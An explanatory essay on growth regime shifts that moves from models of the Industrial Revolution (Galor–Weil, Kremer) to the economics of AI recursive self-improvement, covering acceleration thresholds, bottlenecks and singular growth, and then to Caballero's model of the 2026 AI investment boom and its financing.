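The Industrial Revolution was a regime shift because it lastingly changed the growth of living standards, but economists disagree about what kind of shift it was. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) collects historical estimates that show no growth in European income per person between 500 and 1500. Income per person then grew by 0.1 per cent a year until 1700 and by 0.2 per cent a year until 1820. English real wages in 1800 were about the same as in 1300.

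Thomas Malthus described a negative feedback loop that would keep incomes flat. Better technology raises income, which lets more children survive and more people marry. The larger population has less land per person, so income falls back, and the lasting effect of the technology is a larger population.

Galor and Weil add two positive feedback loops. In the first, which runs slowly for thousands of years, a larger population produces more ideas and so faster technological progress, which supports a larger population. The second links progress to education. Children can learn all they need by watching their parents when technology hardly changes, so schooling is not worthwhile. It becomes worthwhile when technology changes quickly, and educated workers then speed up progress further.

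As an invented example of how the loops interact, suppose parents provide no schooling while technology improves by less than 2 per cent per generation. For each percentage point above that, they provide 5 years of schooling, up to a maximum of 10. Each year of schooling adds 0.3 percentage points to the rate of technological progress. The loop gain is then 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. Because this is greater than 1, once parents begin to provide schooling, the amount keeps increasing until it reaches the maximum.

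| Progress due to population size alone, per generation | Stable states |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | No schooling and 0.5% progress |
| 1.5% | No schooling and 1.5% progress, or 10 years of schooling and 4.5% progress |
| 2.1% | 10 years of schooling and 5.1% progress |

As population slowly grows, the rate of progress rises from 0.5 to 1.9 per cent, but schooling stays at zero and Malthus's loop keeps income flat. At 2 per cent, the state without schooling disappears in a fold. Once population alone produces progress of 2.1 per cent, the next generations receive 0.5, 1.25, 2.4, 4.1, 6.6 and then 10 years of schooling. Population plays the role of the outside condition p in the worked equation, except that the economy itself drives it up. If population later fell back to the level that produces 1.5 per cent, the economy would stay in the high state.

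In the full model, faster progress first raises population growth, because families can afford more children. Later, parents have fewer children and educate each one more, and income per person grows steadily. This matches the order of events in England, where births per woman fell after the 1870s. Average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 9.1 years for those born around 1900. In an interview with Thought Economics, Galor describes the change as technological progress reaching a "tipping point".

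The economy in Galor and Weil's model stays in the low state until that state disappears, so it does not need a shock to leave. They note that a shock could move it to the high state earlier, while both states exist, but they do not pursue this. In several models from the 1950s, the poor state was a poverty trap, and a country needed a burst of investment to escape it. *Inside the black box of population growth* (Le Fur, 2025) credits the economist Patrick Buttrick with suggesting in 1958 that slow changes in culture or technology could make the poor state disappear instead.

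### One accelerating process

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains much of the same history without a vanishing state. He assumes that each person is equally likely to invent something, so technology grows in proportion to the number of people. Technology in turn limits population. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population itself:

dP/dt = kP²

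When population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Growth like this is called hyperbolic, and it would reach infinity at a finite date. Some models of AI research also produce hyperbolic growth.

Kremer tested this against estimates of world population going back a million years. In his basic fit, annual population growth rises by about 0.52 percentage points for every additional billion people.

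| Year | World population (billions) | Growth per year from Kremer's fit | Estimated growth per year over the following period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1900 | 1.63 | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.02 | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 2.33% | 1.81% |

Kremer's equation fits world population well until the 1960s and then fails. Started in 1900, it gives a population of 7.0 billion in 1990, when the actual figure was 5.3 billion. Continuing the growth rate of the early 1900s would have given 3.4 billion. In 1960, three electrical engineers extrapolated a similar equation and concluded, presumably in jest, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

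Kremer's fuller model avoids this outcome. Population takes time to respond to higher income, so it falls further behind as technology improves faster. Income per person therefore rises slowly until families begin to have fewer children. Population growth then slows and income grows faster, a shift that does not require a second stable state.

Kremer's most striking evidence comes from regions that rising seas cut off from each other after the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. If population had no effect on technology, the chance that the two orders would match is 1 in 24. But Galor and Weil also assume that more people produce more ideas, so this evidence supports both accounts.

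### Why the same history allows different forecasts

The two models fit much the same history because both include Malthus's loop and the effect of population on ideas. Both produce a long period of flat income and slowly accelerating population growth, then rising income, and finally smaller families. They differ mainly in whether growth changed abruptly once schooling began to pay. Kremer's tests for a break in 1800 do not settle this, because he found one only when he left out the years after 1960. The early data are also weak. Many prehistoric population figures come from multiplying the area people occupied by the population densities of modern hunter-gatherers, so some of the apparent growth may reflect migration to new land rather than better technology.

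If Kremer is right, a forecaster in 1700 could have predicted the coming acceleration from a chart of population growth against population, as long as they didn't assume a constant growth rate. If Galor and Weil are right, the same chart would have shown the pressure building, but not how fast technology had to change before parents would pay for schooling, or how much faster progress would become once they did. In both accounts, extrapolating income per person would have misled the forecaster, because the changes that eventually raised it were happening in population and technology.

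Neither account is easy to test further, because the world has industrialised only once. Galor and Weil accept that their model does not fully apply to countries developing today, which can import technology instead of waiting for their own population to produce it. Collins finds Galor's wider theory coherent in *Galor’s Unified Growth Theory*, but suspects that such models try to explain too much. Federico and Tena (2023) use newer population data to argue that economists need to reconsider what caused the population changes of the past two centuries, which are central to both models.

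Hanson (2000) interprets the history of world economic growth as a sequence of at least three distinct modes, each faster than the last. He rejects an endless series of ever faster modes, because world output would become infinite in finite time, but he considers one more mode possible.

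## When AI that helps build AI makes progress self-amplifying

In Kremer's account of history, more people produce more ideas, and better technology supports more people. This loop runs slowly because people take decades to raise and educate. AI systems do some of the research that improves AI, which creates a similar loop. It could run much faster because a company can start more copies of these systems whenever it has spare chips.

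The loop begins when researchers find better algorithms, so that the same computing power trains a more capable model. The model then helps with research by writing code, running experiments and suggesting changes to its successor, and researchers find the next improvement sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026 algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700.

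Many people call this loop recursive self-improvement, but they mean different things by it. In a note for METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write that some people use the term for any help AI gives to AI research, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for research without humans. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate of AI capabilities rises even though human labour, compute and other outside inputs do not increase. Progress that speeds up only because companies buy more chips would not count.

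### The condition for acceleration

Economists describe each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the compute needed to train a given model halves. The growth rate of A is its increase per year, dA/dt, divided by A. The growth rate therefore rises with A only if a 1 per cent increase in A raises dA/dt by more than 1 per cent.

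A higher A affects future improvements by two routes. Past discoveries directly make new ones easier, by providing tools, or harder, by using up the easy ideas. Better algorithms also produce more capable models, which speed up research. Elasticities multiply along a route, and the effects of separate routes add up, so Cunningham and colleagues arrive at this condition:

d + c × u > 1

Here d is the direct effect of A on dA/dt, c is the effect of A on capability, and u is the effect of capability on dA/dt. As an invented example, suppose a 1 per cent increase in A directly raises dA/dt by 0.4 per cent. The same increase in A also raises capability by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent increase in capability raises dA/dt by 0.2 per cent. The sum is 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, so A's percentage growth rate falls as A rises. If models become twice as useful to researchers, u doubles to 0.4 and the sum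 rises to 1.2.

With the number of researchers and chips fixed, and a first doubling of A that takes a year, later doublings take the following times.

| Sum | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 21 months | 42 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 7 months | 3.4 months |

In industries from farming to semiconductors, d has been well below 1, so steady progress has needed ever more researchers. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find that the direct route is not enough. Self-sustaining acceleration would therefore need the route through AI capability, or further loops such as AI revenue paying for more chips.

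The threshold at 1 separates patterns of growth, not two stable states. A keeps rising even below the threshold, so the system has no stable level from which to jump. If something lowered the sum from 1.2 to 0.8, the growth rate would begin to fall at once, without the hysteresis of the murky lake. Past improvements would remain, but only because researchers would still know the algorithms. Galor and Weil's model of schooling differs in having both a slow and a fast stable rate of progress at the same population.

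Just crossing the threshold also changes growth very little. At a sum of 1.01, each doubling of A takes only 0.7 per cent less time than the one before. Growth becomes abrupt only if the sum rises well above 1 or stays above it for a long time.

### How close AI research is to the threshold

To estimate where AI research stands relative to this condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it. Subtracting d from both sides and dividing by 1 − d gives c × u/(1 − d) > 1. They then split u into the effect of capability on research effort and the effect of research effort on algorithms, so the condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

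One of these is the return to research. When growth is steady, it equals the rate at which algorithms improve (the growth rate of A) divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume both have tripled each year, which makes the return 1.

Another is the effect of algorithms on capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The score has risen by about 6.5 points each time training compute grew by a factor of 2.7, and they assume that better algorithms help as much as extra compute. Raising the score by one point therefore requires algorithms that are roughly 15 per cent better (1/6.5 is about 0.15).

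The remaining number is how much an extra point of capability adds to research effort. There is almost no direct evidence for it, but we can calculate from the other two numbers how large it has to be. If gaining a point requires algorithms that are 15 per cent better, and developing those requires 15 per cent more research effort, the loop accelerates only when an extra point adds more than 15 per cent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic, which makes both, would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than 15 per cent.

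Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing two dates. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code, a tool in which the model writes software. Studies at the time had not established that AI helped engineers, and Becker and colleagues (2025) found that it made them less productive. In April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9 per cent per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). That is about 0.6 times the gain per point needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

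The 9 per cent could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely too high, and people judging their own productivity have little to compare it with. The survey appeared with the release of Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points refer to a different model, Opus 4.8. Engineering is also only part of research. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithms are improving, and published estimates of that range from about threefold to tenfold a year. Changing one assumption at a time has the following effects.

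| Assumption | Gain per point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original calculation | 9% | 15% |
| AI doubles productivity instead of quadrupling it | 4% | 15% |
| The fourfold gain applies to only a third of research effort | 3% | 15% |
| The whole gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 19% | 15% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 9% | 7% |

The two assumptions that lower the gain have some support. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and by one estimate, salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. The assumption about the last 8 points is invented, although Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. They argue that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Laboratories' own measures of automation are also rising.

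The figures for research effort mostly predate coding agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is now growing faster than threefold a year and algorithmic progress is not keeping pace, the gain needed is above 15 per cent. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. AI research was more likely below the threshold than above it, since engineers' reports are probably exaggerated and coding is only part of research, but the data are not enough to determine how far below.

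As with Arctic warming, a loop gain of g, if it is below the threshold of 1, multiplies the effect of an outside push by 1/(1 − g). If the gain stayed at 0.6 while companies added researchers and chips at a steady pace, algorithmic progress would eventually settle at about 2.5 times the rate those additions would cause alone. On a chart, the transition to this faster rate would look like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

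### A crossing that need not show on a chart

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a closely related threshold by a different path. He borrows an idea from epidemics, where the reproduction number is how many new infections each infection causes. In AI research, it is how much further progress each small gain in capability produces:

R = recursive gain ÷ hardening of the frontier

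The recursive gain is how much a small increase in capability raises later research productivity. The hardening is how much harder that increase makes the next one. When R is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next.

In Burtsev's model, the recursive gain and the hardening both depend on capability, x, which runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current research methods. The recursive gain is a constant, a, times the share of AI's contribution that survives testing, review and deployment. That share is 1/(1 + e^(−kx)), so it starts at a half and approaches 1. The hardening is β/(1 − x), which grows without bound as x approaches 1. In one of his scenarios, a = 3, β = 2 and k = 10.

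| x | Share that survives | Recursive gain | Hardening | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 2.64 | 2.50 | 1.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.98 | 2.95 | 3.33 | 0.88 |

R is above 1 only while x is between about 0.11 and 0.30. With the other values in Burtsev's scenario, x takes about five years to cross that range. Capability rises by about 0.039 a year during this period, and the pace varies by less than 1 per cent, so a forecaster would see a straight line. The loop mainly offsets a slowdown of nearly 40 per cent that would otherwise have occurred over the same period.

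Burtsev then varies only *a*. He places human-level AI at x = 0.5 and superintelligence at x = 0.8, and sets the pace so that, without feedback, human-level AI would arrive in 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys. Improvements take half a year to feed back into research.

| Scenario | a | Highest R | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
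| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Brief, weak crossing | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These figures illustrate how the model behaves and are not forecasts. Burtsev says that nobody has direct estimates of a, β or k. In the table, feedback that stays below the threshold ("smooth scaling") still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. Stronger feedback shortens the stage after human-level AI far more than the stage before it, so a forecaster who misjudges its strength could be wrong by a few years about human-level AI and by decades about what follows.

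The two fastest scenarios start with R at 1.5 and 3.75, so AI research would already be self-amplifying. That is hard to reconcile with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of about 0.6. If a is chosen so that R starts at 0.6, R peaks at about 0.85 and never crosses the threshold, though it might with a different β or k.

New research methods could also restart the process. If a breakthrough raised the limit from 1 to 1.5 when x was 0.4, R would rise from 0.88 to about 1.6. Burtsev's model therefore allows several bursts of amplification, each ending as researchers use up what the latest methods offer.

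Measuring a single laboratory can miss the threshold at which progress becomes self-amplifying. Suppose each of two laboratories turns one unit of its own progress into 0.7 units of further progress, and gains 0.4 units from each unit the other makes. Either laboratory's progress would fade if it worked alone, but if both advance by one unit, each then gains 1.1. In one of Burtsev's illustrations, three laboratories that share improvements widely take 2.8 years to go from human-level AI to superintelligence, while three that share little take 6.1 years, even though the first group puts in 20 per cent less effort.

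### How abrupt the acceleration could be

When the sum of elasticities is 1.2, each doubling of A takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings take 7.7 years in total. In the equation, A therefore reaches infinity on a definite date, as population does in Kremer's equation. Growth of this kind is called singular growth.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*, use continuous models of this kind. They combine a technological loop, in which progress in one research field helps others, with an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years.

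A version with software alone shows why this can happen. If AI systems do the research, research labour equals the available compute times the efficiency with which they use it, so doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. But a larger workforce duplicates more work, and new ideas become harder to find. Suppose doubling the workforce raises output by 62 per cent, while doubling efficiency makes the next percentage gain 41 per cent harder. Because 1.62/1.41 is about 1.15, the growth rate rises by about 15 per cent each time efficiency doubles. This corresponds to a sum of 1.2.

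Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that in equations like these every improvement takes effect immediately. In practice a developer has to design, train and test a model before it can help to build the next one. If this generation time has a minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount, so growth may be extraordinarily fast but can't become infinite in a finite time. For example, a quantity that starts at 2 and is squared every month has 309 digits after ten months, but it is still finite after a century.

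Singular growth requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. In an example Ord takes from a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, computer speeds first double in two years. The researchers are programs running on those computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If generations instead took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, they would also shrink towards zero, but their total length would grow without limit, so there would be no finite end date. The size of each improvement hardly matters, because once infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, even adding the same small amount in each one produces singular growth.

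Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and designing better pretraining takes months. Changing the software around a finished model can take seconds, but such changes would probably soon stop producing improvements if the model stayed the same. He considers it plausible that growth would first speed up as AI shortened the generation time, then continue at a fast but constant percentage rate, and finally level off.

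The objection changes the end of the curve much more than its early part. If, in the earlier case of 1.2, each turn of the loop doubles A and takes at least three months, the continuous and stepped versions are the same for the first 5.8 years, when A has doubled ten times. Anyone trying to prepare in the first five years would therefore face the same growth in both versions. After 7.7 years, the continuous version reaches infinity, while the stepped version has completed 17 doublings, putting A at about 130,000 times its starting level.

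In Burtsev's model, there is also a limit on how fast a small gain can grow: at most a factor of R per development cycle, however much effort a company adds. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the gain can at most double in that time.

The six years in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues are therefore best read as the time until growth becomes too fast for their equations to apply. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to become literally infinite. He also warns that growth can be dangerous without a singularity, because a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

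His argument also limits what can be inferred from Cunningham and colleagues' condition. A sum above 1 shows that growth is accelerating now, but the sum may fall later, and singular growth depends on the whole future path. Rising growth rates don't prove that growth is singular either. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the pattern continued, it would outgrow any exponential but never become infinite in finite time.

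Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. It gives better chip technology about 65 per cent and producing more chips about 80 per cent. If these subjective estimates are roughly right, the software loop is the least likely to sustain acceleration, but it could produce the most abrupt change because the other two loops are slowed by the need for new machines and factories.

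### Bottlenecks and growth spurts

Bottlenecks that better algorithms don't remove can also slow AI progress. Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks hold up the whole. Suppose a project's tasks must be done one after another, and AI does half of the work 100 times as fast. The project goes only about twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. If AI does 90 per cent of the work at that speed, the project goes about 9 times as fast, and at 99 per cent, about 50 times.

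The last step in that example, from 90 to 99 per cent, has a far larger effect than anything before it. This fits Davidson and colleagues' finding that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. The size of the last step also means that a few tasks requiring human judgement, such as deciding which experiments are worth running, could hold research back for a long time.

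Research also needs compute for experiments. According to one estimate, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on work other than the final training of its models. If AI systems produce ideas faster than chips can test them, extra ideas become less valuable. How well research labour can replace experimental compute is one of the most important unknowns, because it determines how quickly the benefit of more capable models would fade. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this, but their results were inconclusive.

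The compute available for the final training run may also limit progress. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the limit with an extreme case in which capability is compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or compute, whichever is smaller. With compute at 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 20 adds nothing until compute grows. However, researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at a fixed scale.

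Data could be another limit, particularly if gains credited to better algorithms often come from better data. Filtering a model's training text may give most of its benefit the first time. AI systems might weaken this limit by designing new training exercises for their successors, at least where a computer can check the answers.

A direct test suggests that AI systems can exhaust easy improvements quickly. METR researchers gave agents a growing budget to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed, but their returns fell much more slowly. Spending more on running the agents therefore brought little further progress, though this result comes from a single run on one well-defined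 task, and more capable models might level off only after more spending.

Bottlenecks can turn a self-sustaining acceleration into a temporary growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI helps improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times as efficient reduces the total from 100 to 55, but making it 100 times as efficient reduces the total only to 50.5. No further improvement can bring it below 50, so overall efficiency can at most double unless AI also learns to improve the other process. Some processes also have little room for improvement themselves. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

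During such a spurt, the sum of elasticities may be above 1, and measuring it would correctly show a self-sustaining acceleration. The sum falls as the untouched process comes to make up most of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues think spurts are likely because AI helps with some parts of training much more than others, especially those where it is easy to check whether a change has worked.

The same unevenness may limit the effects outside AI research. The loop needs only the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, such as coding and optimisation. These could improve faster while broader abilities, such as working in unfamiliar settings or judging a messy problem, improve at their old pace. Mathematics and software might then change within a few years while output in most of the economy grew much as before. But an AI system that began by optimising benchmarks might discover a way to learn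 from far fewer examples, and the acceleration would then spread to other kinds of work.

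## How AI investment can sustain or undo itself

AI research needs chips and data centres, and companies can keep building them only while someone will pay for them. Investors provide more money when they expect AI to earn more, so their expectations affect how much equipment exists a few years later. Most debate about the high share prices of AI companies is about whether they are a bubble, meaning that future profits cannot justify them. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, describes a third possibility, in which prices are too high and later fall, but by then the investment they encouraged has moved the economy to a new stable state.

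### Two stable levels of capital

In the July 2026 revision of Caballero's model, firms use two kinds of capital. Conventional capital is the buildings and machines that people work with. AI capital, such as a data centre running trained models, does tasks that would otherwise need people. The total labour available is

N = 1 + γKₐ

where 1 stands for the human workforce, Kₐ is the amount of AI capital, and γ is the labour that each unit of it supplies.

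When firms add machines without adding workers, each extra machine earns less. This negative feedback is weaker for AI capital because firms can add AI labour along with the machines. Each unit of capital then keeps earning the same amount until firms run short of data, electricity or ways to use more AI labour.

The earnings of AI labour go to the owners of capital. Caballero assumes that owners save more readily as they become wealthier, which makes them content with a lower return:

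R = ρ/(1 + θW)

Here W is their wealth, ρ is the return they would require if they had no wealth, and θ is the strength of this saving motive. In his numerical example, ρ is 7 per cent and θ is 1, so owners require 3.5 per cent when their wealth is 1 and 2.3 per cent when it is 2. A lower required return supports more capital, which makes the owners even wealthier.

The economy rests where capital earns just enough to cover this return and its own wear:

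d(K) = q̄[δ + ρ/(1 + θq̄K)]

K is total capital, d(K) is what one unit earns in a year, and δ is the share that wears out each year. Here q is the price of capital relative to the cost of building it, and q̄ is the value of q at which companies build just enough to replace what wears out.

As capital grows, the right-hand side falls steadily. Earnings, on the left, fall faster at first, then stay flat while firms adopt AI, and fall again once firms can use no more of it. The two sides can therefore be equal at three levels of capital. The middle level is unstable, like the threshold on the S-shaped curve for household assets.

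| | Low stable state | Threshold | High stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capital | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.53 |
| Yearly earnings per unit of capital | 0.091 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Return owners require | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Workers' share of income | 66.7% | 65.0% | 62.3% |
| Wages (low state = 100) | 100 | 101.2 | 103.5 |

The capital levels are from Caballero's example, and the other rows follow from his equations. Wages are higher in the high state even though workers get a smaller share of output, because output is 11 per cent larger. Caballero calls the numbers illustrative and did not fit them to a real economy. His model has no unemployment, so it leaves out any fall in consumer demand from job losses.

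### Why the move depends on shared beliefs

To get from the low state to the threshold, capital has to grow by 11 per cent. Its growth depends on its price:

growth rate of K = ψ log q − δ

A smaller ψ means that it costs more to expand quickly. In the example, ψ is 0.4, so a price 5 per cent above q̄ makes capital grow by about 2 per cent a year and takes it past the threshold in five and a half years. But investors with accurate expectations would not pay that price. Owners have to consume less while they finance the construction, so they demand a higher return during those years, and capital does not earn enough to provide it. The economy therefore stays in the low state although the high state exists. (This result needs further conditions on how prices and capital move together, which Caballero assumes in general and checks only for his example.)

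Excessive optimism can start the move. In the example, a path to the high state opens if all investors believe that capital earns 0.29 percentage points more per year than it really does. This overestimate plays the role of p in the worked equation, and at that level the low state disappears in a fold.

The low state returns if the belief fades too soon. It fades because the extra earnings never appear:

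x = x₀/(1 + ht)

where x₀ is the initial belief, t is the time in years and h is how fast investors learn. Caballero compares two runs that both begin with a belief in an extra 5 percentage points, about 17 times the minimum. When h is 0.05, the belief takes 20 years to halve, and capital passes the threshold in time. When h is 1, the belief halves in the first year and is down to half a percentage point after nine. The price sinks back towards q̄, capital grows ever more slowly, and the move fails. The price then drops abruptly, and capital shrinks back to its old level as companies stop replacing all that wears out.

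In the January version of Caballero's paper, optimism could justify itself. High valuations could sustain the move to the high state, and a loss of confidence could cause an equally self-fulfilling crash. In the July version, the move is harder to achieve and costs investors more, because it requires them to earn less than they expected during the build-up.

Caballero separates three questions that the bubble debate treats as one: whether the technology is productive, whether peak prices last, and whether the capital remains after prices fall. The technology is equally productive in both of his runs, and peak prices do not last in either, but the capital remains in only one. A crash in AI shares would therefore settle only the question about prices. Caballero quotes Keynes, who wrote in 1931 that the construction of 1925 to 1929 had greatly enriched the world even though some of it was ill-judged.

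### How much rests on the assumptions

Without the saving motive, owners would require a 7 per cent return however wealthy they were, and the second stable state would disappear because the equation would have only one solution. Caballero draws on research by Straub (2019), in which richer households spend a smaller share of any extra wealth. Owners in Caballero's model can put their savings only into productive capital. Real savers can also buy houses, government bonds or foreign shares, which could weaken the loop considerably.

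The high state also requires each unit of AI capital to save more in wages each year than it costs to replace the part that wears out. Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, argues that adding ever more data and computing power cannot produce the promised intelligence and profits, and that the data-centre bubble will pop. If he is right about profits, the high state may not exist. Even productive AI may not be enough if firms can use only a little of it. In the example, the limit is 0.167 units of AI capital, and the high state vanishes if that limit falls below about 0.06.

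The lifetime of chips matters even more. Caballero assumes that all capital wears out at 5 per cent a year, so half of it would be gone after about 14 years without replacement. Rice (2026) models AI hardware separately and finds that AI capacity moves halfway back to its usual level in about seven quarters, while conventional capital adjusts over roughly a decade. Faster wear raises the right-hand side of the equation. The following results come from solving the equation again, changing only δ.

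| Share of capital that wears out each year | Stable states in the example |
|---|---|
| Below about 4.9% | High only, which the economy reaches without excessive optimism |
| About 4.9% to 5.2% | Low and high |
| Above about 5.2% | Low only |

At 6 per cent, the high state reappears only if firms can use more than six times as much AI capital as Caballero assumes. Other parameter values would give a wider range, so this narrow band is weak evidence of how likely a real economy is to have two stable states. Data centres also contain buildings and power equipment, which last longer than chips, and the right average lifespan for the whole economy is uncertain.

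The cost of expanding quickly affects whether companies can build enough capital before optimism fades. If they have to wait for grid connections or new buildings, capital grows more slowly and optimism has to last longer. In October 2026, for example, Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

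### The boom in late 2026

The four largest spenders nevertheless planned to invest far more in 2026 than they had expected at the start of the year, according to the capital spending forecasts Fitzgerald collected. Capital spending covers buildings, equipment and other lasting assets.

| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
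| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

This spending now uses almost all the cash the four companies' businesses bring in. Between January and September they invested $497 billion and earned $498 billion in cash from operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish news report. (Fitzgerald puts the investment at over $515 billion.) A year earlier they had $144 billion left over. Alphabet and Meta also stopped buying back shares, on which they had spent more than $66 billion in the same months of 2025. This resembles the model, in which owners forgo income to pay for construction, although real shareholders can sell shares if they want cash.

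The model has no debt, and owners bear every loss themselves. That seemed close to reality in October 2025, when the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that debt was not financing the boom, so a fall in share prices need not harm banks (HotNews.ro, *Șefa FMI avertizează despre un risc al creșterii investițiilor în AI*). In January 2026, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, forecast that companies would rely increasingly on debt, though it rated the risks to financial stability as moderate. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle then issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. We cannot tell from that sum what share of AI investment relies on debt, because companies also use bonds for other purposes and some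 data-centre builders borrow from private lenders.

In circular financing, a technology company invests in an AI developer, which uses the money to buy the investor's products. For example, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in a developer that then buys $10 billion of its chips. The chip maker's sales rise by $10 billion before any outside customer has paid for AI. If higher sales lift its share price, it can finance the next deal more easily. On 16 November 2026, IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva said that circular financing among AI companies had grown to slightly more than $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt (Daily Tribune, *IMF: World economy ‘standing on one leg’ amid AI boom*, 2026).

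This loop differs from Caballero's, which works through the saving of wealthy owners. Circular deals can prolong optimism by making it harder for investors to gauge outside demand. In Caballero's terms, they could lower h and give capital more time to reach the threshold. But they could also end the move early, because debt falls due on fixed dates and a developer that cannot repay may have to stop building even if its technology would eventually be profitable.

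Georgieva warned that the world economy was "standing on one leg" and that a sudden retreat from AI could weaken growth and threaten financial stability. She also said circular financing was not huge and recent market movements had been orderly. According to Realtid's *IMF-chefen varnar*, UBS analyst Tim Arcuri estimated that at least $50 billion would disappear if Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, withdrew from its financing commitments. That is about 7 per cent of the four companies' planned spending. UA.News' *IMF chief Georgieva warns of $1 trillion in circular AI financing risks* describes the IMF's adverse scenario, in which US shares fall by 20 per cent and world output in 2028 is 1.1 per cent below the main forecast. Either an ordinary downturn or a return to a low stable state could cause a loss of that size.

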